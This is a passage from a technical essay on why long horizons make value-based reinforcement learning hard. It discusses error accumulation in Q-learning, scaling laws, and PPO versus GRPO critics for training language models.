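Long horizons may be hard because the updates contract too slowly to converge, or because each update leaves a small error that carries into later updates. Park and colleagues examined this with a combination lock of up to 4,096 states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. One-step and 64-step Q-learning had similar TD errors, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with the distance from the goal.

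A rough calculation suggests that accumulated error is a likelier explanation than slow propagation of information. The target network moved 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each of 5 million gradient steps. If the current network fits its targets closely, this amounts to about 25,000 full Bellman updates, and information can cross the longest lock in about 4,096. But if every one-step estimate misses its target by 0.1 in the same direction, the errors add up to about 410 over the whole lock. With 64-step targets, the chain has only 64 links, so the same error per link adds up to 6.4.

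Under the correct actions the lock is a corridor, so its transition matrix P, with the terminal state removed, has only zero eigenvalues. The inverse (I − P)⁻¹ adds up the one-step errors along the path. The linear analysis explains how these errors accumulate, but not why the network leaves an error at each step or why larger networks don't remove it.

The robot experiments used γ = 0.999, so by the same reasoning, reducing the common error 100-fold would take about 920,000 of the 5 million gradient steps. Training five times longer helped in the humanoid maze but not significantly on the other three tasks. Slow learning may therefore matter in the maze. Accumulated error better explains the tasks where looking further ahead helped and longer training did not.

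Neither explanation accounts for the failure on the eight-cube task, where looking 50 steps ahead still produced no successes. A method that learned no values and only imitated the recorded behaviour, using one policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them, had a 20% success rate after a million training steps on the full data. The task was difficult largely because the policy was hard to represent. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) similarly identifies a bottleneck in the policy network, which becomes less sensitive to the goal as the horizon grows.

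Later work mostly shortens the chain of value estimates. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that updates spanning h steps reduce the factor by which errors accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). At γ = 0.999 and h = 50, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 20. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) instead keeps the usual targets and penalises inconsistencies between estimates many steps apart. This improved on both one-step and n-step learning across a range of robot tasks.

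*Transitive RL* (2025) estimates the value of a long route by joining the values of two shorter ones. *GTRL* (2026) explains that a route of T steps then needs, at best, on the order of log T updates instead of T. For example, repeated doubling reaches 4,096 steps in 12 rounds. Taking the maximum causes overestimation here too, because a search for the best midpoint tends to choose one whose estimated value is too high. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) avoids this search by training on short segments of recorded routes first and then combining them. Its errors accumulate more slowly, but this step learns only the values of the recorded behaviour, so finding better routes requires another objective.

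### Predictable scaling

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about scaling. Using three algorithms on several sets of simulated control tasks, they measured how much experience an agent needs to reach a given score. If σ is the number of updates per step of experience, the amount is approximately

D_min + (β/σ)ᵃ,

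where D_min, β and a are constants fitted to the task and the target score (and β is not the momentum parameter). More updates therefore save data, but never below a minimum. Fits to small runs predicted the needs of larger ones. The predictions depended on reducing the batch size and learning rate as σ increased, which limited overfitting and plasticity loss.

This result is compatible with that of Park and colleagues. Rybkin and colleagues predicted the resources needed to reach scores that their agents could achieve while collecting new data. Park and colleagues gave agents fixed data for tasks with much longer horizons, and the scores often levelled off far below the maximum. Smooth scaling on one task is weak evidence that the same method will work on a task several times longer. Neither result follows from the eigenvalues of P, which do not determine how well a network of a given size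 will fit its targets.

### Language models

Reinforcement learning for language models is a boundary case, because the most common methods make no Bellman updates. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setting. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the reward comes at the end. People usually set γ = 1. The text only gets longer, so no state can recur. Every eigenvalue of P is therefore zero once we remove the finished answers, as in the corridor.

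The widely used method GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In its standard form, every token in an answer gets the same score:

(reward − group average)/(group standard deviation).

There are no value estimates here, so γP has no value error to multiply. The length of the answer still matters because of noise. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the variance of a simple complete-return gradient estimate, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps.

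The older method, PPO, does train a critic and can bootstrap. Its trace parameter τ controls how much weight goes to distant rewards. Yuan and colleagues found that PPO failed on long mathematical answers when τ had its usual value of 0.95. At that value, a reward 100 tokens away contributes less than 1% of its size to a critic's target. As in the corridor, the path length determines how many updates a reward needs to travel back. Each target extends about 20 tokens ahead on average, so a table of values would need roughly 500 rounds of updates to carry a reward back through 10,000 tokens.

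Yuan and colleagues set τ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the critic learned from complete returns, but kept a lower τ for the policy. They also pretrained the critic, because bias in its initial estimates made answers shorter and shorter. Together, the changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0. The full gain required both changes, so bootstrapping was only part of the problem.

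According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, but interest in critics has since revived. Many of the newer critics also learn from complete returns, including those in *VAPO* (2025) and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026). An error in such a critic can distort the policy's updates, but it does not enter the critic's later targets, so the feedback loop in the linear analysis is absent.

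Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches, where a critic's ability to reduce noise is most useful. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO at about 1,000 answers per update, and it drew level with the versions that relied less on the critic. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks.

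Some methods for long tasks, in which an agent may take many actions before it gets a reward, are returning to bootstrapping. *FOCUS* (2026) uses a critic to score each segment of a task from the estimated values at its two ends, and trains that critic on sampled continuations. *VIMPO* (2026) trains the policy, without a separate critic, so that the values it implies satisfy a Bellman equation. The linear analysis applies most directly when a critic learns from its own later estimates, as it does with τ below 1. Even then, the path length and the kernel determine the speed of convergence, because the eigenvalues of P are all zero.

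### What a snapshot can still diagnose

A local linear analysis can be useful at a particular moment even if it does not hold throughout training. In the two-state example with the extra parameter u, the local factor is 1 + 0.4α at the start and about 1 − 0.4α at the end. Each factor correctly describes how the estimates are changing at that time, but it would be a mistake to apply the first to the whole run. Yue and colleagues likewise use their eigenvalue test only as a local description.

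In the explosions that Bu and colleagues recorded, the growth factor per update changed over time, so the logarithm of the estimates did not rise in a straight line. On the walking task, a straight line fitted to the early growth reached the danger level a median of 32,000 steps before the estimates actually did. But runs with faster early growth still tended to explode earlier. The early growth rate correctly predicted which run would explode first in 78% of comparable pairs on the walking task and 98% on a task with a four-legged robot. Bu and colleagues measured this growth directly, without computing an eigenvalue, so the result supports using local growth rates as a warning sign but does not test the kernel theory.

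Convergence rates can also help explain why a critic learns slowly. Mustafin and colleagues point out that the cause may be approximation error, poor optimisation or value iteration itself, and that these are hard to tell apart without knowing how fast the exact update would converge. In the combination lock, slow propagation is an unlikely explanation because an exact update would need less time than was available.
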